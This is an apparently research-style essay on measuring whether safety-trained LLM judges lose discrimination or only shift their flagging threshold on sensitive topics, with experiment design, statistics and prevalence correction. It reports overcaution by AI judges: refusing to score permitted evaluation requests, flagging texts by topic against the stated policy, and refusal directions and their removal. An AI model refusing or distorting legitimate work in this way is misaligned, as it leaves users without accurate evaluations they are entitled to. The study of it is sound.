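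The gap may also have a simpler explanation, which is that models refused some kinds of question more often than others. They refused 42% of the questions about LGBTQ+ issues but were fairly accurate on the ones they answered. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but with poor accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores .75 on the first kind of question and .65 on the second, whether or not it refuses, and that it refuses 42% of the first and 10% of the second. With equal numbers of each, the refused answers average .73 and the accepted ones .69. This would produce a gap like the published one even though refusal was unrelated to accuracy on any given question. Comparing refused and accepted answers to the same question would avoid this problem.

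The average gap disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 questions, which three language models had rated as sensitive. They argue that the veto applies only to the narrow range of subjects that safety training targets. That is possible, but the same result would appear if the questions in the smaller set happened to favour the refused answers.

Other evidence in the study is stronger. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three successive stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from .60 to .67 and stayed there. Adjusting a single direction in a model's internal activations moved refusals from 0% to 100%, and removing that direction led the model to answer questions it had refused. These results are better explained by a filter on what the model says than by a loss of knowledge.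 Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that a model could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

This makes it more plausible that safety training moves a judge's threshold and leaves the underlying evidence intact. But the models were reporting opinions in a survey, where a refusal is easy to recognise. A judge that has to choose between "error" and "no error" may have no way to refuse, so its reluctance could look like an ordinary verdict.

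## How should an experiment that separates the two be built and analysed?

To separate ability from bias, an experimenter can plant factual errors in half of the passages on a sensitive topic and half of those on a neutral one, then compare the judge's hits and false alarms on each topic. In the example used here, a judge decides whether short biology passages contain a factual error. Half of the passages are about dangerous viruses and half are about plants, and half of each group contain one error. Because errors are equally common in both groups, a judge that considers only the topic can't earn a high d′. Factual accuracy is also unrelated to safety, so flagging a virus passage for its subject is right only by luck.

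### Planting the errors

The experimenter should write the errors into the passages, so as to know in advance which passages contain them. If one fact in a correct passage is changed, the new word may look out of place, and a judge could flag it without knowing the subject. The experimenter could avoid this by building groups of four from two subjects and two facts, as Dong and colleagues did with two tools and two rooms.

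| | "... stores its genes as RNA" | "... stores its genes as DNA" |
|---|---|---|
| The measles virus | Sound | Faulty |
| The smallpox virus | Faulty | Sound |

Each subject and each ending appears once in a sound passage and once in a faulty one, so neither alone predicts the answer. The same two facts determine whether each of the four passages is sound. A version about plants could pair each of the two stages of photosynthesis with each of the two parts of the chloroplast where they take place.

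An experiment can also keep the answer's text and change the question. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. Each faulty answer was paired with an identical answer to a question about a date before the replacement, when the citation was correct. In a pilot, these pairs showed that a 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. Few biological facts depend on a date, though changes in the official classification of viruses could supply some.

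The errors should also resemble ones people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) identifies common types of error from published corrections and simulates them by replacing words.

### Making the topics equally hard

The errors need to be about equally hard to spot on both topics. If the virus errors are subtler, any reader will have a lower d′ on viruses, and c will shift along with the midpoint between the two curves, as it did between Hu's benchmarks.

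The experimenter can't use the judge under test to make the topics equally difficult, because adjusting the errors until it did equally well on both would remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect. It would be better to have biology students judge the passages without reference works, and to adjust the errors until their hit and false-alarm rates matched across topics. The students' performance is only a rough guide to what is difficult for a language model. For example, a developer may have filtered texts about dangerous viruses out of the training data, and the judge would then discriminate less well on that topic because it knew less about it.

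Matching can also miss a feature that matters. Shah and colleagues included decoys, in which a newer standard had amended the cited one without replacing it, so the citation was still correct. They matched the decoys to the real replacements on subject area, title, dates and length. They noticed only after running the judges that a replacement usually repeats much of the old standard's summary, while an amendment does not. Where the titles were nearly identical, the median similarity of the summaries was .80 for replacements and .17 for decoys. The judges could therefore have used the similarity of the summaries, in part, to tell replacements from decoys.

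An easy safeguard is to score some rules that involve no understanding before testing any judge. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how much rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdicts, did this for its own items. Choosing the longer of two texts was right 48% of the time in one task and 51% in another, close to the 50% expected by chance. An earlier version of the benchmark had rotated the wording of its instructions in step with the right answers, so the wording gave the answer away. For the biology passages, the experimenter could try flagging the longer passage in each pair, flagging the passage with the rarer words, and training a classifier on word counts alone.

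*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how hard it is to remove such cues. Zhu wrote ten claims for each of 15 science questions and built 210 short answers, each containing some of the ten. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a sentence of similar length that said something else about the same subtopic, but left others out without a replacement. Longer answers therefore still tended to contain more of the ten claims (a correlation of .63).

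### Why people should check the passages

Even when errors are planted, the passages need checking, because a supposedly sound passage may contain an accidental mistake and a planted error may turn out to be true. Using another language model to check hundreds or thousands of passages can remove the very items on which models fail.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Three commercial models checked the labels of English and Quebec French pairs that groups of people had already judged. Tang and Qu then looked at the pairs whose labels most people supported. Ten small open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the main checker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had disputed than on those it had accepted.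 Removing all the disputed pairs raised the open models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In a Dutch repeat with the method fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points.

The checkers were also poor at finding bad labels. When they chose the better sentence in each English pair, they caught between 9% and 20% of the labels that most people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. Only 19 English pairs had such labels, so these percentages are rough.

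Checking the virus passages with a model that shares the judge's bias would hide that bias. Suppose the judge would wrongly flag 42 of 100 sound virus passages, but a model from the same family checks them first and disputes 30, including 25 of the 42. If the experimenter discards those 30, the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 24% (17 of 70). With a hit rate of 96%, c changes from −0.8 to −0.5 and d′ rises from about 2.0 to 2.4, so the judge looks less biased and better at discriminating on viruses than it is.

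Models from the judge's own family are the riskiest choice because they probably share the most training with it, but using another developer's model may not remove the risk. Nine of Tang and Qu's ten open models came from developers other than the three that made the checkers, and the gap appeared in every combination of checker and model.

The items that people dispute also tend to be harder for models. Pairs that a single person disputed were 13.7 points harder than the rest. But a dispute over grammar is a matter of opinion, whereas a checker can look up how the measles virus stores its genes. The checkers should therefore use reference books, record a source for each decision, and finish before any judge sees the passages.

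### Asking the judge

The experimenter then puts four kinds of request to the judge, each in a new conversation.

| Request | What the answers measure |
|---|---|
| Does this passage contain a factual error? Is everything in this passage correct? | d′ and c on each topic, and any preference for "yes" or "no" |
| How likely is this passage to contain an error, from 1 to 5? | An ROC curve for each topic |
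| Which of these two virus passages (or two plant passages) contains an error? | Discrimination without a yes-or-no threshold |
| Which of these two passages, one on viruses and one on plants, contains an error? | Whether the topic itself counts as evidence |

The two yes-or-no questions are true opposites, unlike "harmful" and "acceptable". The experimenter has to convert all the answers to "error" or "no error" before analysing them. The first version of JudgeSense included a reversed question without converting the answers, so it counted a judge's correct answers to both questions as a contradiction.

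Each question should also come in several wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same item under two instructions with the same meaning, and repeated one instruction unchanged to see how often the verdict varied anyway. On a test of factual accuracy, rewording the instruction reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points more than repeating it did. A result from a single wording could therefore be specific to that wording. Every prompt should state the same share of faulty passages for both topics, because the stated share can move c.

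In the comparisons, each pair appears in both orders. The two passages on the same topic should come from different groups of four, because matched pairs would inflate the result.

The judge should rate the passage, not its confidence in its own verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the judge most prone to rejecting correct restaurant recommendations reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected them and 94.9 when it accepted them. A curve based on those numbers would show almost nothing. If the service returns token probabilities, the experimenter should record them too.

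After giving a verdict of "error", the judge should identify the error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 98% of correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, so the judges weren't right merely because they rejected everything. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. That rule is too strict for computing d′. A false alarm has no right reason, so the rule would apply only to hits and lower d′ artificially. It works better as a separate check. Suppose a judge flags 98% of faulty virus passages and 98% of sound ones, so d′ is 0. If each passage has five sentences, a judge choosing at random would locate the planted error 20% of the time. A judge that locates it 85% of the time can detect errors, but its threshold for flagging a passage is so low that its verdicts don't show this ability.

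### When the judge refuses to score

A safety-trained judge may refuse to give a verdict, most likely on the sensitive topic, and no analysis can recover d′ or c for a judge that never answers. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare how heavily chatbots had moderated their replies to sensitive statements. Gemini blocked every request on safety grounds, so they used two other judges.

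Occasional refusals are easier to overlook. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a Claude judge that refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever answer it was given. The published average covered only the other four, and the original report did not disclose this. In JudgeSense, one Claude Sonnet judge declined about 25% of requests to compare passages from medical research on COVID-19, and another 22% of its replies were unreadable. A smaller Claude model declined none of the same requests.

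The experimenter should record verdicts, refusals and unreadable replies as separate outcomes, and report how often each occurs in each cell. Companies mark refusals differently in the data they return, so a program that recognises only one company's marker will report no refusals for the others.

If we leave out the refused passages, we assume that the judge would have done as well on them as on the rest. Bounds show how much the results depend on this assumption. Suppose the judge refuses 50 of 200 faulty virus passages and 50 of 200 sound ones. It flags 126 of the remaining 150 faulty passages and 24 of the remaining 150 sound ones.

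| How the refused passages count | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | .84 | .16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| All judged wrongly | .63 | .37 | 0.66 | 0 |
| All judged correctly | .88 | .12 | 2.35 | 0 |
| All judged "error" | .88 | .37 | 1.51 | −0.42 |
| All judged "no error" | .63 | .12 | 1.51 | +0.42 |

With a quarter of the verdicts missing, d′ could be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.35. With 5% missing and similar rates on the rest, the range narrows to about 1.7 to 2.1. Shah and colleagues counted every unreadable reply as a mistake, which gives only the lower bound on d′.

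If the judge refuses faulty and sound virus passages equally often and never refuses plant passages, its refusals depend on the topic. The user can't use them to detect errors, even if the judge's verdicts on the remaining passages are excellent.

### One regression for all the verdicts

A regression can estimate all the quantities of interest at once. Let P be +½ for a faulty passage and −½ for a sound one, and let T be 1 for viruses and 0 for plants. The chance that the judge answers "error" is

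P(error) = Φ(β₀ + β₁P + β₂T + β₃PT + u)

This is a probit regression, because Φ, the area under the standard bell curve, turns the sum into a probability. The random effect u allows some items to look more suspicious than others. With u set to 0, z(H) on plants (T = 0) is β₀ + β₁/2 and z(FA) is β₀ − β₁/2. Their difference is d′ = β₁, and the negative of their average is c = −β₀. On viruses, d′ is β₁ + β₃ and c is −(β₀ + β₂). The topic term β₂ is therefore the drop in c from plants to viruses, and the product term β₃ is the change in d′.

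The three explanations of a flag predict different coefficients for a judge with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 on plants. Under plain detection, β₂ and β₃ are both 0. If the judge's threshold is 0.8 lower on viruses, β₂ is 0.8 and β₃ is 0. If the judge flags 90% of virus passages regardless of their content, β₂ is 1.28 and β₃ is −2.

Vuorre's tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) checks the regression against a hand calculation for one participant in a memory experiment. Both give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.06, but the regression also gives a standard error for each estimate.

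Many programs code P as 0 and 1 by default, and the topic term then measures the change in z(FA) instead of the change in −c. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026), a tutorial based on speed dating, gives the change in c under this coding as −γ − δ/2, where γ is the topic term and δ is the product term. Suppose a judge's d′ falls from 2 on plants to 1 on viruses while c stays at 0. The false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 31%, so γ is +0.5, which looks like a lower threshold. But δ is −1, so the change in c is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

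The random effect is needed because errors cluster. In Zhu's experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 checked science answers against lists of claims, 25 of the judge's 85 errors fell on five of 130 claims. Treating each verdict as independent would understate the uncertainty in the results. In the biology experiment, the two passages about the same subject should at least share a value of u, and preferably each group of four should, since their answers depend on the same facts.

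Adding u also changes the units of the coefficients. If u has a variance of τ², measured relative to the remaining noise, dividing each coefficient by √(1 + τ²) recovers the usual d′ and c. When half of the variation between passages comes from features that the matched passages share, τ² is 1, and a coefficient of 2.83 corresponds to a d′ of 2. The correction can be very large for repeated runs, because a near-deterministic judge gives almost the same verdict every time. If each passage has its own random effect, the remaining noise is then tiny, and the coefficients can become very large without any gain in ability.

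The same model can include the reversed question through two added terms, W and TW, where W is +½ for "Does this passage contain a factual error?" and −½ for "Is everything in this passage correct?". β₂ then averages over the two questions. The coefficient of TW measures how much the judge's preference for one answer word differs between topics, and its size is twice that difference.

Samara recommends such models over adding 0.5 to every count, partly because they stabilise estimates when some rates are 0 or 1. But if the judge flags every faulty virus passage, the model's finite estimate of d′ will depend heavily on its assumptions, and the experimenter will need to test the judge with subtler errors.

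### How many passages?

Estimating d′ takes far more passages than estimating c to the same precision. For independent passages, the standard error of d′ is approximately

SE(d′) = √[H(1 − H)/(n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA)/(n₀ × φ(z(FA))²)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound passages and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. With 100 of each, a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20, φ is .28 in both terms. Each term is then .16/(100 × .28²), or about .020, so the standard error of d′ is about .20. c is half the sum of the two z-scores, so its standard error is half as large, about .10.

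Comparing two topics adds the uncertainty of both. With n passages per cell, the standard error of the difference in d′ is √(8.16/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 at the usual 5% level, that standard error must be about .107, which requires about 710 passages per cell, or more than 2,800 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.3 in c requires only about 180 per cell, because the standard error for c is half as large at the same sample size, and halving a standard error otherwise requires four times the sample.

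A finding that only the threshold moved can be an artefact of sample size. If a judge's threshold (c) and discrimination (d′) both differ by 0.3 between topics, an experiment with 180 passages per cell has an 80% chance of detecting the difference in c but only a 29% chance of detecting the difference in d′. About 57% of such experiments would show a significant difference in c but not in d′.

Samara's worked example shows the same imbalance. The simulated groups had the same d′ and different thresholds. The estimated difference in c was 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.64, and the difference in d′ was −0.14, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.49. Samara correctly concludes that the groups differ in c and not in d′, but the estimates alone are also consistent with a large loss of discrimination.

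To claim that d′ stayed the same, the experimenter should use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller. In the usual test, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within that margin. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a Bayesian version for comparing automated graders with human ones.

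A reasonable margin depends on what the judge is for. If d′ is about 1.7, a loss of 0.3 lowers the share of same-topic pairs that the judge gets right from 88% to 84%. With a margin of 0.3 and no true difference, the judge needs about 780 passages per cell for an 80% chance of passing the test. With 180 per cell, it can't pass, because the interval extends about 0.35 on each side of the estimate. Dubois and colleagues mention a common default margin of 0.1 standard deviations, which would require about 7,000 passages per cell if applied to d′.

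Using matched pairs reduces the number of passages needed to detect a difference in d′ but increases the number needed for c. If the two passages in each pair share half of their variation, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 570 passages per cell instead of 710 for d′, and about 210 instead of 180 for c. Finely graded ratings could reduce the number needed for d′ to about 470 unmatched passages per cell, if the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.

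The experiment needs more passages if they are clustered. If every source text supplies five passages and their verdicts have a correlation of .2, the experimenter needs 1 + 4 × .2 = 1.8 times as many passages, which turns 710 into about 1,280. Testing the same passages under more prompts is not a substitute for adding new ones. For example, the three commercial models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* shared only eight unsafe and 20 safe requests. With hit and false-alarm rates of .80 and .20, d′ would have a standard error of about .6 under any one of the 72 prompts.

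These formulas are least reliable when rates are close to 0 or 1. The experimenter can run a pilot to get more realistic rates, then use them to simulate the whole experiment many times and run the planned regression on each simulated dataset.

The comparisons between topics need fewer items. If the topic adds δ of about 0.75 to the evidence, 200 pairs, each with a sound virus passage and a faulty plant passage, combined with the main experiment, give an estimate of δ with a standard error of about 0.16.

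### Is safety training the cause?

Even a clear difference between viruses and plants would not show that safety training caused it. The judge may have been trained on less text about viruses, or may have learned from ordinary text that claims about them are often wrong. Comparing one open model at several stages of training helps separate these causes. Zahraei and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tracked refusals over three stages.

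The experimenter runs the same passages through a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from before safety training and one from after it, then compares the topic effects. If c was 0.2 lower on viruses than on plants before safety training and 0.8 lower afterwards, the training stage accounts for 0.6 of the difference. A general improvement in d′ cancels out because it affects both topics. If d′ was already lower on viruses before safety training, missing knowledge or harder passages explain that gap better than safety training does.

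The earlier checkpoint should already follow instructions, because a model that has only learned to continue text may answer badly when the format is unfamiliar. Developers often mix safety examples with other training data in the same stage, so a cleaner experiment is to train two copies of one checkpoint, one with the safety examples and the other with an equal number of ordinary ones. This is affordable mainly for small models, so the results might not hold for the largest judges.

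If the verdicts at two checkpoints were independent, comparing topic effects between them would double the variance, and detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 1,420 passages per cell for d′ and 360 for c. The required numbers should be lower, because both checkpoints judge the same passages and will tend to make errors on the same ones.

Removing refusal from a finished model is a poor substitute for this comparison because it also changes unrelated decisions. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that two models altered this way predicted rising share prices 7 and 12 percentage points more often than the originals. Any two checkpoints being compared also need to receive exactly the same prompt. Fafuła had to discard one run because an altered model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions.

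A result from one model doesn't establish a general effect of safety training. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so adding more of them helps less than it seems to. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 25 judges from eight developers, including seven from one developer. When they accounted for which judges shared a developer, their standard errors grew by 37% to 63%, and two of their four effects no longer clearly exceeded the size they had set as important.

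### From results to explanations

The table below assumes a margin of 0.3 for both c and d′, passages of equal difficulty, and few refusals. "Equivalent" means the result passes the equivalence test, and "clearly" means the 95% interval excludes 0. Where the table indicates a topic-dependent threshold, the reversed question and comparisons between topics can help show whether the judge favours an answer word, less readily clears virus passages, or counts the topic as evidence.

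| c on viruses compared with plants | d′ on viruses | Choosing between two virus passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent to d′ on plants | As accurate as on plants | Plain detection |
| Clearly lower | Equivalent to d′ on plants | As accurate as on plants | Topic-dependent threshold |
| Not measurable, because the judge flags nearly every virus passage | Not measurable | As accurate as on plants | Topic-dependent threshold, set extremely low |
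| Any result | Equivalent to 0 | About 50% correct | Topic-driven verdict |
| Any result | Clearly above 0 but clearly lower than on plants | Better than 50% but worse than on plants | A partly topic-driven verdict, or less knowledge of viruses |
| Clearly lower | Not clearly different from d′ on plants, but not equivalent | Too few pairs to tell | Undecided between a topic-dependent threshold and a partly topic-driven verdict |

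## When is a topic-dependent threshold an error, and can it be corrected?

A topic-dependent threshold is an error when it differs between topics by more than their base rates and the seriousness of each kind of mistake justify. The base rate, p, is the share of texts that have the property. If errors are common in passages on one subject and rare in passages on another, a judge that applies the same threshold to both makes more mistakes than necessary. Users who know a judge's hit and false-alarm rates on each topic can correct its totals, and if it gives graded scores, they can also move its cut-off. Neither correction helps when d′ is near 0.

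### The best threshold

A judge should flag a text when clearing it has the higher expected cost. Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often evidence of strength x comes from texts with the property than from texts without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text has the property are L(x) × p/(1 − p). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

L(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

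For two bell curves of equal width, with x measured from the midpoint between them, L(x) = e^(d′x). Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the best threshold:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, defines the cost of a false alarm as the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm, and the cost of a miss as the value of a hit minus the value of a miss.

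With a d′ of 2, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best c is 0 when half the passages contain errors and 1.47 when 5% do. In the 5% case, a judge with a c of 1.47 judges 96% of passages correctly, compared with 84% at a c of 0. But it catches only a third of the errors, and a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 95% of passages. For an editor who considers a missed error 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c at the 5% error rate is 0. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, warn for this reason against calling a threshold optimal without saying what it is optimal for.

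The two-topic judge's c is −1.0 on sensitive topics and +0.5 on neutral ones. Multiplying the difference of 1.5 by the judge's d′ of 2 gives 3, and e³ is about 20. Both thresholds could be right if the odds of an error were 20 times as high on sensitive topics, or if a miss mattered 20 times as much there relative to a false alarm. If misses and false alarms mattered equally on both topics, errors would have to occur in 88% of sensitive passages and 27% of neutral ones, which is implausible for a textbook.

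The best c also depends on d′. If 20% of passages on both topics contain errors, and misses and false alarms are equally serious, the best c is 0.69 for a d′ of 2 and 1.39 for a d′ of 1. When a judge discriminates less well on one topic, c × d′ is therefore a better measure to compare, because its best value depends only on the base rate and the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms.

### What remains after stating the rates and costs

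To measure topic aversion, an experimenter can make the base rates and the penalties for errors the same across topics, tell the judge so, and see how much of the shift remains. Suppose the prompt in the biology experiment says that half the passages on each topic contain an error and that misses and false alarms count equally. The best c is then 0 on both topics, and nothing in the task justifies a c of −0.8 on viruses.

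However, the judge may not use this information correctly. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds of answering "AI" would rise by ln 16, or 2.77. *Represented but misread* found that models without post-training moved by less than the stated odds warranted, and most post-trained models moved by more. An overreaction doesn't distort the comparison if it is the same on both topics. But a judge that ignores the stated share may rely instead on what it learned in training about how often claims on each topic are wrong, which would look like aversion.

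Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested whether models follow what they are told about how bad each type of error is. They gave each model short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should refer every patient whose probability exceeds 1/(1 + R), or about 17% when R is 5. The researchers could therefore infer the R that best explained a model's recommendations.

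With no costs in the prompt, R varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. When the prompt stated a cost ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning, as did DeepSeek's models when they reasoned first. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted without reasoning.

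The same study shows how easily one can overrate the threshold as an explanation. An earlier test had found that the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients, which gives a d′ of 1.2 and a c of +0.67. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to an unstated preference against unnecessary visits, because GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, had an AUC of at least .95. But under the equal-variance model, a judge with an AUC of .95 would catch about 85% of emergencies at the same false-alarm rate, and the researchers acknowledge that the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral also raised the share of emergencies caught by about half without adding unnecessary referrals, whereas a lower threshold alone would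 have increased both.

Some models don't apply a threshold even when the prompt supplies the necessary information. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models the probability that an answer was correct and the minimum probability at which they should give it. When that minimum rose by 40 percentage points, the probability at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 began answering rose by only 7 to 31 points, and in Tulu 3 it fell. An experimenter should therefore vary the stated rates and costs on a neutral topic first. If c doesn't change there, stating the same rates and costs for both topics won't equalise the model's thresholds.

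### When the topic is part of the property

The meaning of "harmful" depends on the subject, unlike that of "contains a factual error". Requests about explosives may be malicious more often than requests about gardening, which raises the base rate, and missing one can do more damage. Some rules also forbid a subject outright, as the companion-chatbot rule did with sexual conversations, so a verdict that follows the topic is correct. A lower c on a sensitive topic therefore isn't evidence of aversion until someone has written down what counts as harmful there under the rule. A judge with a fixed idea of harm may still ignore the rule. An experimenter can check for this by changing the rule and counting how many verdicts change.

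Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave altered safety policies to 13 judges, three of them built for safety. One policy declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another declared any mention of a safety-related subject unsafe, including a question about where to find help with self-harm. On a set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. Their accuracy was up to 15 percentage points lower under the altered policies than under the ordinary one. They did about as well with no policy in the prompt as with the ordinary policy, so a good score on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a judge has followed its instructions.

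When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified every text correctly, but the Claude models misclassified 15% to 35% of the harmful texts that mentioned no ball sport. The correct answer for these texts was "safe", so the errors are presumably false alarms caused by a sensitive topic that was irrelevant to the task. But the judges had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and a model may be reluctant to call a harmful request "safe" even if it knows that the request mentions no ball sport.

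An experiment with different labels supports this explanation. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B" and defined the two classes without mentioning safety, altering the policy changed more than twice as many verdicts as it had with the original labels, though still fewer than it should have. Results under the ordinary policy hardly changed. Neutral labels are a simple remedy for a judge that ignores its policy, but models can also prefer one letter, as Llama-3.1-8B apparently did in Hu's tests, so users should try both ways of assigning the letters to the classes.

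Adding two to four correct worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and hit rate) only slightly, from .68 to .71 on the multilingual prompts, and examples with the wrong labels raised it to .69. Explaining unfamiliar terms helped more. On prompts containing slang or events from after July 2025, a short explanation raised the average score by .06, presumably because the judges lacked the knowledge to tell safe from unsafe.

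The policy experiment is a limited measure of bias because it used only two realistic alternatives to the ordinary policy. It also reports accuracy and changed verdicts instead of hits and false alarms, so it can't distinguish a threshold that didn't shift enough from poor discrimination under the new rule.

### Recovering the true rate

A topic-dependent threshold also distorts any statistic that counts the judge's verdicts. Suppose 10% of passages on both topics contain errors. Given its hit and false-alarm rates, the two-topic judge flags

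(.10 × .98) + (.90 × .50) = .55 of sensitive passages

(.10 × .69) + (.90 × .07) = .13 of neutral passages

Anyone who took these figures at face value would conclude that errors were four times as common in sensitive passages.

The true rate can be recovered if H and FA are known. If r is the share of texts the judge flags, then r = pH + (1 − p)FA, which rearranges to r = FA + p(H − FA). Solving for p gives

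p = (r − FA)/(H − FA)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It gives (.548 − .50)/.48 = .10 for the sensitive passages and (.132 − .07)/.62 = .10 for the neutral ones.

Each topic needs its own H and FA. The last column shows the results of using the average of the two topics' rates, an H of .835 and an FA of .285, for both topics.

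| Topic | Share flagged | Corrected with the topic's own rates | Corrected with averaged rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 55% | 10% | 48% |
| Neutral | 13% | 10% | −28% |

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) recommends correcting each group separately when error rates differ between groups. It also points out that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed rates are incompatible with the data. The 48% is between 0 and 1, so this check can't show whether the rates assumed for it are wrong.

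*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to language model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in H and FA. In simulations with an H of .90 and an FA of .30, intervals based on the raw share almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In a test on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

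The correction works even when the labelled texts and the texts in use have different base rates, so a crossed test in which half the passages are faulty can supply H and FA for a textbook in which 5% are. But H and FA must be the same for both sets of texts, and planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones would make H too high. The correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly assumes that GPT-5.4's hit rate of 87% and false-alarm rate of 3%, measured on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, hold across all 65,704 pairs.

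### When H − FA is small

Dividing by H − FA magnifies every error in the other figures. If n is the number of texts the judge has screened, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled texts with and without the property, the standard error is approximately

SE(p) = √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × FA(1 − FA)/n₀ + p² × H(1 − H)/n₁] / (H − FA)

If each topic has 100 labelled passages of each kind and n is very large, the two-topic judge's corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points on neutral topics and 9.4 on sensitive ones. Nearly all the uncertainty on sensitive topics comes from the false-alarm rate, so most further labels should go to sound passages.

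It may be better not to use the judge for this purpose. If people checked 200 randomly chosen sensitive passages and counted the errors, the standard error would be 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats counting by hand with the same number of human labels. Even in the most favourable case, where the true rate is 50% and the judge can label unlimited texts, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of text must be right about 85% of the time to beat hand counting. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

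*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a shared correction made a comparison less accurate when H − FA was small and differed between the models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (H − FA = .09) than Qwen's (.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same H and FA put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. This correction increased the error, and its interval wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma. Correcting each model with its own H and FA gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

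Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share that people found in a hand-checked sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining texts, giving those verdicts little weight if the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type also need a hand-checked sample with the same base rate as the other texts, so the test passages, half of which are faulty, would be unsuitable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the statistical theory for the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which requires a nonzero H − FA.

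When a property is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 1% of posts break a rule, a judge with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% will flag 2.9% of posts, mostly innocent ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction will be wrong if the judge makes more errors on high-risk content than on the texts used to measure its error rates, as a judge with a low threshold on sensitive topics would. Estimating the false-alarm rate also requires enough labelled texts without the property. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one judge's rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates fell below zero.

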